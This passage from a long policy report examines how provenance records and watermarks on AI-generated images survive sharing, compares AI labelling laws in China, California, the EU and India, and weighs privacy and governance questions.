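2. The generator gathers the assertions into a structure called a claim and signs it with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the generator usually embeds in the file.
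3. Cropping changes the picture, so the old hash no longer matches. Elena's editing program checks the generator's manifest and then writes a new one, with a new hash and the crop listed as an action. It attaches the old manifest as the picture's "parent" and signs the result with its own key.
4. The social network makes smaller, compressed copies for different screens, which changes the data again. To keep the chain intact, it has to sign a new manifest for each copy, as the editing program did.
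5. The messaging app and the second network can pass on only what they receive. If the record is still there, the second network can read it and label Tom's post.

C2PA calls the hash a hard binding because it ties the manifest to one exact version of the file. The history before that version is less certain because the cropped file no longer contains the original picture, so a later reader cannot check the original against the generator's hash. The reader must rely on the editing program's note that the old manifest was valid, much as the Singapore exchange relies on the Lisbon exchange to have verified Maria. The history can also omit an edit. If Elena cropped the picture in a program that ignores manifests and then opened it in one that supports them, C2PA says the signer of the next manifest would implicitly vouch for the crop, even though the signer's software did not make it.

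### Which signers count

C2PA uses the same kind of certificate as secure websites. In January 2024 it introduced a trust list of the authorities that may issue these certificates, which it now runs through a public conformance program. To get a certificate for its camera or software, a company must sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that the product meets C2PA's requirements. The certificate then records the product's security level. If a certificate does not trace back to the list, a validator can still confirm that the manifest is intact but will report the signer as untrusted.

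The list covers tools but not the people who use them. Publishers who want to put their name to a picture add a separate identity statement with a second certificate, according to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026). IPTC sets technical standards for the news industry and keeps its own list of verified news publishers for this purpose. The second certificate costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year, which a national broadcaster can easily afford but a small newsroom in a poor country may not.

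C2PA's list has a narrower purpose than a register of crypto exchanges. A listed editing program only has to produce its records correctly, and Elena can use it for anything she likes.

### Recovering a lost manifest

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) points out that a signature is designed to fail if anyone alters the file, while an AI watermark is designed to survive a good deal of alteration. C2PA uses the name "durable credentials" for the combination described earlier, in which a surviving watermark leads to a copy of the manifest in an online repository.

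A fingerprint does the same job without changing the picture. Software calculates it from the content, and near-identical pictures have near-identical fingerprints, so the software can search the repository for close matches. Because the matching is approximate, C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

The validator also has to know which repository to query, a problem similar to finding the exchange behind a crypto address. Companies keep most watermarking methods secret because published ones are easy to reverse, so no single reader works for all of them. IPTC says the standard currently requires validators to query every watermarking system on a C2PA list. One proposal is to add a simple open watermark that identifies which proprietary system to query, but C2PA has not yet added this to its formal specification.

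Companies that use the same watermark may still not detect it in each other's content. OpenAI has announced that it will add Google's SynthID watermark to its images, alongside C2PA records. But Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that its Gemini assistant can currently recognise only content made with Google's own tools.

Young and colleagues looked for combinations of these methods that would let a validator confirm a picture's origin with near certainty, and found two. The validator can check a signed manifest in the file, or use a watermark to recover a manifest created and signed in a highly secure setting. Fingerprints did not qualify, and they are expensive to run at scale, though investigators can use them for manual work on important cases. Ordinary cameras that sign pictures offline did not qualify either, because the owner controls the device. Young and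 colleagues recommend secure hardware inside the camera to protect the signing process.

They also advise platforms to show the public only high-confidence results and keep weaker signals for investigators. This would prevent some false alarms but leave many AI images unlabelled even when the platform had fairly good evidence that they were AI-generated.

### What platforms did in tests

In March 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether five platforms labeled AI-generated content as they had promised. It made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the platforms. IPTC then explained many of the failures to label by comparing the signals each generator writes with those each platform reads.

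| Platform | Share labelled | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's content, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's images |

LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score for different reasons. Meta records in ordinary photo metadata that an image is AI-generated, but LinkedIn does not examine that metadata. Google and OpenAI record this in a C2PA manifest, but they use different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler version. If the three generators supplied roughly equal numbers of posts, missing all posts from one would give a score of about 67%.

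The companies share a vocabulary for describing AI content, but they put the description in different places in the file. The crypto industry similarly agreed on one data format but had many delivery networks. Inconsistent placement is much easier to fix than the crypto problem, because no platform needs a rival's permission to read a file it already has. IPTC recommends that generators write the description in both places.

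The scores were higher than in Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, when the same five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. Every platform except Instagram improved. But both audits probably overstate how often platforms label AI content in general, because they used content from well-known companies, many of which had promised to mark it. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks.

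A platform may also read a record without showing it. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. LinkedIn does display the data, through a small icon that users can click for details. But IPTC found that the image LinkedIn serves no longer contains the manifest, so neither a reader who downloads the image nor the next platform can check it. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight major platforms, and all eight removed the record, according to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

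Credentials can be lost before a file is uploaded to a platform. A reporter at The Decoder downloaded a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and found that the download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without them.

The record is rare on the open web as well. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* page reports that only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a manifest in a crawl on 1 July 2026. Of those, 13 were valid, one no longer matched its image, and one had an expired certificate. IPTC says the usual cause of a mismatch is a delivery service that compresses images to make pages load faster. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. None had a camera maker's signature. The sample is small and includes IPTC's own website, but the true rate would have to be hundreds of times higher for credentials to be common.

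Watermarks are supposed to survive the processing that destroys manifests, but the public evidence is discouraging. Reuters found that after simple cropping, Meta's detector missed more than half of the pictures made by Meta's own generator, Muse Image (Sarwar, 2026, *Meta’s detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse*). In August 2026, Indicator looked for detection tools from thirteen AI companies, found six, and fooled all but one of them. According to the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, TikTok says its detector may find only weak signals if a watermark has degraded or the metadata is gone. These results don't give a general failure rate, because the tests covered different tools and changes.

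Some platforms are adding detection methods that need no cooperation from the generator. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in November 2026 X was testing software that automatically detects and tags AI-generated posts. *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (The News International, 2026) reported that TikTok took a seat on C2PA's steering committee in July. A seat does not guarantee that a company uses the standard, since Meta also has one and Indicator found in March that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA records to content from its meta.ai site.

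### How losses add up

Four companies handle Elena's picture after the generator: the maker of the editing program, the first network, the messaging app and the second network. Suppose each preserves the record 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it survives all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. For 90% of records to survive, each company would have to preserve about 97% of the records it receives.

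If three of the companies kept every record and the fourth kept none, the average would still be 75%, but no records would reach the end of the chain. Persuading the worst platform to change may do more good than improving the best ones. A watermark helps because it does not depend on how each company treats the metadata. If it recovered half of the lost manifests, the share reaching the end of the chain would rise from 41% to about 70%.

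### What a missing label means

At present, a missing label or credential is weak evidence either that a picture is real or that it is suspicious. Tom's followers might still take the unlabelled flood picture for a real photograph, and people who have heard about credentials might distrust a picture without them.

If 200 of 1,000 images are AI-generated and the other 800 are genuine photographs, a viewer who hasn't yet looked for a record should put the chance that any one of them is AI-generated at 20%. The table shows how that chance changes when the viewer finds no record, under four assumptions about how common records are. The 41% comes from the calculation above and the 0.22% from IPTC's crawl.

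| Images that still have a record | AI images without one | Genuine images without one | Chance that an image without a record is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% of AI images, 0.22% of genuine ones | 118 | 798 | 13% |
| 20.5% of AI images, 0.22% of genuine ones | 159 | 798 | 17% |
| 41% of both | 118 | 472 | 20% |
| 41% of AI images, 90% of genuine ones | 118 | 80 | 60% |

In the first row, a missing record makes the image slightly less likely to be AI-generated, because AI companies attach records more often than photographers do. If only half of AI images start with a record, as in the second row, the viewer learns even less. In the third row, every camera and generator signs its images, but platforms strip records from genuine and AI images equally often, so the viewer learns nothing from a missing record. A missing record becomes a real warning only in the last row, where almost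 all genuine images keep their records and many AI images lose theirs.

Susser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Anyone can remove metadata before posting, so to deter removal a platform would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious. That would be fair only if genuine content had records too and companies everywhere preserved them. Susser and colleagues suggest using watermarks for the more modest purpose of estimating how much AI content a music service or a scientific archive contains, much as health officials test wastewater to track a disease. Imperfect detection matters less here because nobody has to judge an individual song or paper.

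Organisations that promote credentials disagree about how to treat media without them. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust such media is "Maybe", and it says it does not want a two-tier system in which they are always less trusted. IPTC hopes that missing credentials will eventually be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. IPTC's approach would give publishers a stronger reason to sign their pictures, but it would disadvantage anyone who could not or did not want to.

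### The Nikon certificates

A correctly signed record can also be wrong. In August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. A photographer known as Horshack soon showed that the camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service, according to its email to customers, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

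Suspending the service stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing images until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that Nikon also had no way to make validators reject the signatures. C2PA's software toolkit included code to check for revoked certificates, but the validators that Horshack and others tried still accepted the images.

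*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of C2PA by a team that includes a researcher from the US National Security Agency, gives the example of an AI image signed with a Nikon test camera's certificate. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. This is like a regulator withdrawing a firm's licence while other firms keep accepting its payments because they don't have to check the register.

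### The April 2026 critique and C2PA's position

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets neither of its own two security goals, which are to detect tampering with the record and to detect changes to the protected parts of the file. Their main objection is that validators do not have to check for revoked certificates, so a stolen key can remain useful after its owner has reported it. They also found that:

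- someone could replace the trusted timestamp on a signed image without validators noticing;
- validators in the conformance program sometimes disagreed about the same file;
- the standard lets a device leave some data outside the signature's protection, and the team changed the location on a Google Pixel 10 Pro photo without the validator they used detecting it;
- an image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

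They would not yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They add that the conformance program certifies products largely on the makers' own statements, without examining the source code. If so, being on the trust list is weaker evidence than holding a bank licence, because licensed banks are inspected.

C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply, but its September 2025 paper defends several of the same choices against earlier critics. C2PA argues that the certificates are a proven technology, used for more than 30 years, and that signers can prevent expiry by adding a trusted timestamp while the certificate is still valid. It recommends that signers include proof that their certificate has not been revoked, but doesn't require it, because a camera may be offline when it takes a picture. IPTC, which promotes the standard, said in July 2026 that recent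 versions had fixed problems in the early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps.

The evidence supports part of that defence. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. C2PA's point about offline cameras explains why a signer might leave out the revocation proof, but not why a website that checks images, and is online by definition, should be free to skip the revocation check.

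Two of the weaknesses came from attempts to protect privacy. C2PA made revocation checks optional because a query to the certificate's issuer can reveal which image someone is examining, and it allowed unprotected data so that people could remove a location later. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that neither compromise was necessary, because a validator could download a list of all revoked certificates and check it privately, and an extra signature could cover a removal.

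### Privacy and the opt-in answer

Unlike the travel rule, which exists to identify people, C2PA has tried to leave identity out. Its core standard records which tools made and changed a file, and a separate extension lets people add a name. C2PA describes the whole system as opt-in. In one of its examples, a human rights defender films police violence at a protest and sends the footage to an organisation, which removes the identifying details and keeps a valid record that may help in court.

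The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* questions how well this would work in practice. Records can include the exact place and time of a recording, and the standard does not allow people to remove every type of statement. Companies that build C2PA into their products may also override its privacy guidance. In a study of possible harms, which the Forum quotes, C2PA acknowledges that the tools "may result in human rights violations" and that governments could misuse them.

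Durable credentials protect a record from careless platforms, but they also make it even harder to remove details that someone had good reason to delete. If an organisation deletes the defender's location from a video but an old watermark remains, the watermark could lead a stranger to the stored version that still includes the location. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* identified this risk early.

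IPTC says many tools do not yet support proper redaction. It advises publishers to strip all C2PA data from a picture before publication and add a new manifest containing only facts they will vouch for. The newsroom still knows who the source is, but the public sees only the newsroom's name. This resembles a domestic wire in which the bank sends a reference number and keeps the customer's details, and it is probably the best arrangement for people at risk. But it breaks the chain of earlier records, which an intermediary bank is not allowed to do, and readers have to trust the newsroom about everything that came before.

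The argument that provenance records are opt-in is convincing as long as people are not penalized for leaving them out. If platforms began to demote images without credentials, a photographer in a dangerous country would have to choose between being traceable and reaching fewer people. C2PA's position that such images are not automatically suspect is therefore an important privacy protection, although platforms do not have to follow it.

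### The five questions applied to images

The table compares international payments under the travel rule with images under the C2PA standard, leaving aside any duties that national laws add.

| Question | Payments | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Who attaches the record? | The firm that takes the customer's instruction | The generator or camera, then each program that edits the file |
| In what format? | Required details, in the payment network's message format | Several versions of C2PA, ordinary photo metadata and proprietary watermarks |
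| How does the next party decide whom to trust? | Licences, supervision and its own vetting | A trust list of tools |
| What must intermediaries preserve? | Everything they receive | Nothing |
| What if the record is missing? | Execute, reject or suspend, under a written policy | Each platform decides |

The platform is the closest match to the beneficiary institution. It receives the file before anyone else sees it, has the software to check the record, and can label the post, hold it or refuse it. It cannot reasonably refuse every image without a record, so realistically it can preserve and display the records it finds and look for other evidence when an image has no record.

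Unlike Daniel's exchange, Tom's followers have no duty to check anything and no supervisor, and most will look at the picture for a few seconds. IPTC notes that most viewers do not see credentials unless they install a browser extension or use one of the few sites that show them. Any duty to act on a record therefore has to fall on platforms, and California, the European Union and other jurisdictions have begun to write such duties into law.

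## Laws that require labels on generated content to survive sharing

China, India, California and the European Union now require companies that run AI generators to mark their output, but the rules differ on what platforms must do when someone shares it. Platforms in China and large social networks in India already have to check uploads and label AI content. California will require large platforms to display and preserve provenance records in standard formats from 1 January 2027, while the EU only encourages them to. A video from a country with no labelling law can still reach viewers unmarked in all four places, and no international body puts pressure on that country to pass one.

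Companies have reasons not to mark content unless a law requires it. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, note that OpenAI reportedly did not release a watermark for ChatGPT's text in 2024, partly because it might have reduced use. They studied 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU up to January 2025, only seven of which had passed. The bills and laws often defined AI differently, and some covered only deceptive content.

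### What is in force in December 2026

China's rules are the oldest of the four. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, that specifies the format of the labels. India's amendments to its IT rules, which set conditions for online services, took effect on 20 February 2026, only ten days after the government published the final text.

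California has revised its AI Transparency Act twice since passing it as Senate Bill 942 in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the act's start from January to 2 August 2026. It also added duties, which begin later, for platforms, sites that host generators, and makers of cameras and other recording devices. Senate Bill 1000 (CalMatters, 2026), which took effect on 30 September 2026, removed the threshold that had limited the act to generators with more than a million monthly users. It also ended the exemption for film, television and streaming services, leaving only video games exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

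The EU's rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act, which applies to providers (companies that supply AI systems) and deployers (people or organisations that use them professionally). Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) details how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories must follow the measures worded as "will". Those worded as "encouraged" are optional.

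The table compares the four regimes. "Provider" means the company that supplies the generator.

| | China | California | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since September 2025 | Providers since August 2026; platforms and hosts from January 2027; cameras from 2028 | New systems since August 2026; older ones since 2 December 2026 | Since February 2026 |
| Who must attach a mark | Providers; users must declare AI content they post | Providers of any publicly accessible generator | Providers; deployers must label deepfakes and some published text | Services that create realistic synthetic content; users of large platforms must declare it |
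| What it must contain | Visible label where required; hidden metadata with AI status, provider and content number | Hidden mark with provider, system and version, time, identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content | Machine-readable sign of AI origin; under the code, usually signed metadata and a watermark | Visible or spoken label; permanent metadata with an identifier, where feasible |
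| Whom it identifies | The provider | The provider | Provider's name is optional | The service used |
| What platforms must detect and display | Metadata, users' declarations and other signs of AI, shown as a label | From 2027, standard provenance data | Nothing under Article 50 | Large social networks must obtain and check declarations, and show a label |
| What must stay in place | Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide marks | From 2027, platforms must not knowingly strip standard data, where feasible | Code signatories must try to keep metadata on files their systems process; platforms are only encouraged to | Services must not enable removal of labels or metadata |
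| Hosts of generation tools | App stores must ask whether apps generate content and check their labelling materials | From 2027, must not knowingly offer generators that add no marks | No duty for hosting services | Services offering generators must also block some illegal content |
| Penalties | Set by other laws | $5,000 per violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |

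### What a mark records

Unlike a payment message, an AI label does not have to name the user under any of the four regimes. It shows viewers that software made or changed the content and, in most cases, whose software it was.

California requires the most information about the provider. The hidden mark can contain this information or link to a permanent website that does. The mark must be permanent or extremely hard to remove, as far as is technically feasible. The requirement applies to images, video and audio but not text.

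China requires a visible label for viewers and a hidden one for software. In a video, the visible label must appear at the start for at least two seconds. The hidden label goes in a metadata field called AIGC, which also has space for the distributing platform's name and reference number. China's system is the closest of the four to a payment chain, because each platform adds itself to the record.

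The EU code requires images, video and audio to carry both an invisible watermark and signed metadata stating that the content is AI-generated or altered. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark for text and exempts very short passages. Naming the provider is optional, although the signing certificate will often reveal it.

India's rules cover only sound and pictures that people could mistake for a real person or event. A draft published in October 2025 would have required the visible label to cover at least 10% of the picture. The government dropped that figure and now requires only that the label be prominent.

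The EU offers an optional icon, China relies mainly on words, and California does not prescribe a symbol, so a viewer may see several designs for the same message. Young and colleagues recommend that regulators who require visible marks support one standard design that people everywhere would interpret the same way. They expect people to attack such marks and think a common design would limit the confusion.

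### What platforms have to do

A Chinese platform must first check the content's metadata for a hidden label. If the label identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be. If there is no hidden label or declaration but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. In all three cases, the platform also adds its own details to the metadata.

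India puts similar duties on social networks with more than five million registered users in the country. Before displaying a post, the network must ask the user whether it is synthetic and use reasonable technical measures to check the answer. If the user or the check confirms that it is, the network must label it. A network that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its legal protection for what users post.

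California's approach depends on existing provenance data. From January, large platforms must detect data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users that it is available, and let them inspect it. The duty covers social networks, file-sharing services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. It also covers messaging services of that size if they let people send content to more than 100 users at once.

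Platforms must not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible. This requirement should cover C2PA records, but probably not a proprietary watermark with an unpublished design. A large platform whose compression software discards metadata would have difficulty claiming that it does so unknowingly, given the published tests described in the previous section.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) describes the state's plan as labelling AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying the labels prominently. Platforms must display labels from 2027, but new cameras don't have to add provenance records by default until 2028. Until then, most genuine photographs will still have no record, so the lack of one will be little help in judging whether a picture is real.

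Article 50 puts no duty on platforms. The law firm Covington explains that draft guidelines excluded platforms that only pass on other people's content because those platforms have no authority over the AI system that made it. The final guidelines "strongly encourage" them to preserve marks, according to Mishcon de Reya. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that the largest platforms may have to take against serious risks, but this is not a general duty to preserve a record.

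### Finding the right detector

A watermark helps only if the next party can find software that reads it. The EU code requires providers to offer free detection tools, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Journalists, researchers and regulators always get free access. Users can also ask for a signed copy of the detection result, which records what file they submitted and when.

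By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detection tools work together. They can choose from several methods:

- **A common way to send queries.** One checking service can pass a file to the detectors of several companies.
- **A public signpost.** A simple mark in the content tells software which company's detector to use.
- **A shared detector.** A group of companies runs one service that recognises content from all its members.
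- **Another solution.** A company can use a different method that achieves comparable results.

The crypto industry faced the same problem when exchanges could not tell which network to query about an address. The code tries to prevent separate groups from forming by requiring any shared detector to be open to other signatories and work with outside systems. This is a better start than the crypto networks had, but companies could still choose methods that are slow or difficult to connect.

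The code also requires a provider that closes, or that stops offering a detector without replacing it, to give the detector to the authorities so that they can still check older content.

Someone with access to a public detector can keep changing an image and resubmitting it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues call this an oracle attack, and they recommend safeguards such as multiple watermarks or unique keys before a company opens its detector to the public. California allows reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse, and the EU code encourages limits on the number of requests.

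### One video uploaded in four places

Nadia lives in a country with no labelling law. In December 2026, she uses a local company's generator to make a realistic video of a bridge collapsing. The generator adds no marks. She uploads the video to a large social network in each of the four places.

**China.** The network has to check the metadata, but finds nothing. Nadia must declare that the video is AI-generated, although Chinese regulators would struggle to punish someone abroad for not doing so. If she says nothing but the network detects that the video is AI-generated, it labels the video as suspected AI and adds a record for the next platform. Otherwise, the video continues without a label or record.

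**India.** The network must get Nadia's declaration before the video appears, and then check her answer. If she answered falsely and the check missed it, the video would go unlabelled, as in China. The network is in legal trouble only if it knew about the problem or failed to take the required steps.

California's law places the first duty on the generator's maker, if people in the state can use the generator. Because the state removed the user threshold, the law covers even a small foreign company, though collecting a penalty from one with no American business would be difficult. The social network has no duty until January, and even then it only has to look for standard provenance data, so it could comply fully and still show the bridge without a label.

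**European Union.** The rules cover a foreign provider if people in the EU use its system's output, but incidental or unforeseeable use does not normally count. A company that serves only its home market would probably not be covered. Nadia may also have to label the video, because the rules can cover a foreign deployer who foresees an audience in the EU. The law exempts purely personal use, but that exemption has limits when someone posts a deepfake publicly, according to a Mondaq article on the May draft. The network has no duty under Article 50, so the video can reach viewers unlabelled if neither the provider nor Nadia acts.

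Marking the video well would help, but a gap in one place could still affect the others. Suppose Nadia had used a generator that adds a C2PA record, and the European network had removed it while compressing the file. If someone then reposted the compressed copy in California after January, the second network would have no record to display. An invisible watermark might survive, but California's rule might not require the network to look for it.

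This resembles the sunrise issue in crypto, except that a social network cannot hold back every video that arrives without a record the way an exchange can hold back coins.

### Early evidence of compliance

China has reported the most enforcement. In November 2025, its main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced action against a group of apps that had broken the labelling rules. The measures included summoning companies, ordering corrections and removing apps from stores. In February 2026, the regulator reported action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures don't measure what share of AI content has a label.

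In the EU, the code has broad support, with about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 by 18 November (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 had signed the part on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list did not include the image generator Midjourney, the voice generator ElevenLabs or TikTok's owner, ByteDance. They can comply in other ways, so their absence does not show that they are breaking the law. Signatories promise to mark content, but their signatures do not show that the marks work.

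The duty to mark content from older systems began only on 2 December, so tests from earlier in the year are weak evidence about compliance with it, but they do show how much companies had left to do. Under the EU code, marks and detectors should withstand ordinary changes such as cropping, which often made Meta's detector fail in the Reuters test.

Less than a month after California's law took effect, Indicator could find detection tools from only six of thirteen AI companies. The act required providers with more than a million monthly users to offer one. The result is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the other seven companies broke the law, because some of the thirteen may have been below that threshold or outside the act for other reasons.

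The September rewrite of California's law made early enforcement less likely. It bars lawsuits over earlier conduct that the new version allows, and it replaces the required detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool" that has different rules on privacy and access. There is little public evidence from India either way. Large networks there had ten days to introduce checks that the EU does not require, so patchy early compliance would not be surprising.

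The size of the penalties may affect how seriously companies take these duties. In California, each day of violation counts separately for providers and large platforms. If prosecutors counted one violation a day, a year of violations would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for a large AI company. The daily rule does not mention sites that host generators, so prosecutors might have to count those sites' violations another way. In the EU, a company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

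### Compelled speech

American critics can argue that a labelling law forces people to say something they would rather not. The Constitution restricts this, although courts give governments more freedom to require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a separate California law on election deepfakes, partly because the label it required on a parody video would have filled the screen.

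The AI Transparency Act is easier to defend. It requires a company to add a hidden, factual statement about its own product, and leaves the picture as the user made it. Senate Bill 1000 also removed a requirement to offer users a visible label. The duty on platforms is more open to challenge because they will have to display information about other people's posts, but they will be passing on an existing record without having to give their own opinion of the content.

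The EU sets a lighter labelling duty for creative works, but the final guidelines interpret this exception narrowly. According to Mishcon de Reya, the normal duty applies to an informative deepfake even if it is also creative. A satirist who comments on real events might therefore get less protection than a film-maker.

### Anonymity

A mark that doesn't name a user can still help someone trace them. If a provider gives every video a unique number and records which account made it, the number works like the reference in a domestic bank wire. The public sees only the number, but the provider, or an authority with power over the provider, can look up the account.

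China requires this kind of record only when a user asks for content without a visible label. The provider may supply the content only after explaining the user's responsibility, and must keep information about the recipient for at least six months. India warns users that services may disclose their identity to victims of unlawful synthetic content, as the law allows. Disclosure could help someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video, but it also gives political satirists reason to worry about who might claim to be a victim.

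The text of California's law contains the strongest privacy protection. Its verification tool cannot reveal personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has clearly agreed. Before the person agrees, the provider must warn them that nobody can withdraw the information from copies already in circulation. The EU code tells companies to keep sensitive data out of the mark and states that it creates no general duty to log prompts.

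Another California provision could conflict with identity checks. It forbids providers from requiring more personal information for access to a generator than is "strictly necessary" to comply with the act. Read literally, this could stop a provider from asking who its customers are, unless another law requires it to. The legislature probably did not intend to ban ordinary account registration, but the wording is ambiguous.

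These protections address much of the objection to marks that identify only the tool. They would be less convincing if a government later required providers to link every identifier to a verified person, which providers could do in their own records without changing the mark.

### The burden on small and open-source developers

Large companies can afford watermarking research and detection services more easily than a developer who maintains an image generator in their spare time. California now applies the same duties to both if the public can use their systems, but it lets providers direct users to someone else's verification tool, which should reduce the cost. The EU code lets small companies rely on watermarks and detectors from model developers or specialist suppliers, and simplifies their paperwork.

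The problem is harder for open-source generators because other people may be able to switch off a watermark that the developer included. Susser and colleagues note that critics of watermarking ask what happens to content from models that people run themselves. The EU code takes account of this by letting developers of free and open-source systems warn users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks, whereas other providers must prohibit removal in their terms. Open-source developers must still mark the output of systems they supply.

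California's duty on hosting sites could cause more difficulty. From January, sites that offer a generator's code or weights for download must not knowingly offer a generator that adds no hidden marks. Sometimes the program that runs the weights adds the mark, so a site may not be able to tell from the weights alone whether the finished system complies. Cautious sites might remove lawful research models. The word "knowingly" gives sites some protection, and clear guidance on which files count as a generator would give them more.

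California has a clearer procedure for licensed systems. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report which it did. If the licensee does neither, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. The earlier version of the law required the provider to revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to TechInformed.

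This is similar to the pressure a correspondent bank can put on a bank that sends poor data. But intermediary banks have to look for missing details, while a California provider has no duty to monitor its licensees, and if it doesn't, it may never learn enough to have to act.

### Who would do FATF's work?

In finance, FATF's public assessments put pressure on countries, as do foreign firms that are wary of dealing with countries that do badly. Parts of this system exist for AI labels. C2PA publishes a technical standard and certifies products, and the European Commission and national authorities oversee the EU's rules. But neither the EU nor California rates other countries' labelling laws. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, reports that the experts who led work on the marking part of the EU code described the European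 rules as aligned with California's. The rules do align on the basic duty on providers, but much less on platforms. Becker, who co-wrote the California act, called the matching start dates unprecedented coordination between the two governments, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed applying FATF's method to AI more broadly, through an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of individual companies. Countries would regulate their own developers, and the organisation would check whether each country's rules and enforcement met international standards. Members would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified countries, and could restrict exports of specialised chips to those countries.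 The proposal was modelled on FATF and the UN bodies for aviation and shipping.

The proposal focused on the safety of civilian AI, not on labels. Its main attraction was that an international body would not have to inspect thousands of companies. Countries would also have a commercial reason to join, since their exporters could otherwise lose customers. But the largest AI powers would have to agree on the standards and let outsiders judge how well they enforced them. Customs officials would also need a way to find out which AI systems had contributed to a product.

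Governments have since created several weaker forms of cooperation. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to adopt transparency measures, including ways to identify AI-generated content, and to report on what they have done. National AI safety institutes formed a network in November 2024 to cooperate on testing. In July 2025, China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and in August the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. None of these arrangements includes certification of countries with trade penalties for those that fail.

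Certification would have less force for labels than FATF's assessments have in finance, because a social network that treated all videos from Nadia's country as suspect would mostly punish people who had filmed real events. It would probably help more to agree on one metadata format, open access to detectors and require European platforms to preserve records. None of these steps would need a new international body.

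Certification would also work poorly for generators that people can run without a company. Even if Nadia's country passed a strict labelling law and earned a certificate, she could download an open-weight model and remove the software that marks its output, so her video would still arrive with no record.

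## Model weights: signatures and lineage records after copying and modification

A developer can sign a model's weights so that anyone who downloads a copy can confirm that nobody has changed them. The signature stops matching once someone retrains, merges or compresses the model, because each of these changes the files. The record of where the model came from then depends on what each new developer chooses to write down. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, about three quarters of repositories name no parent model. Researchers can often identify a missing parent from the weights themselves, an option that doesn't exist for payments, but the tests are new and some are easy to evade.

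### Signing the original files

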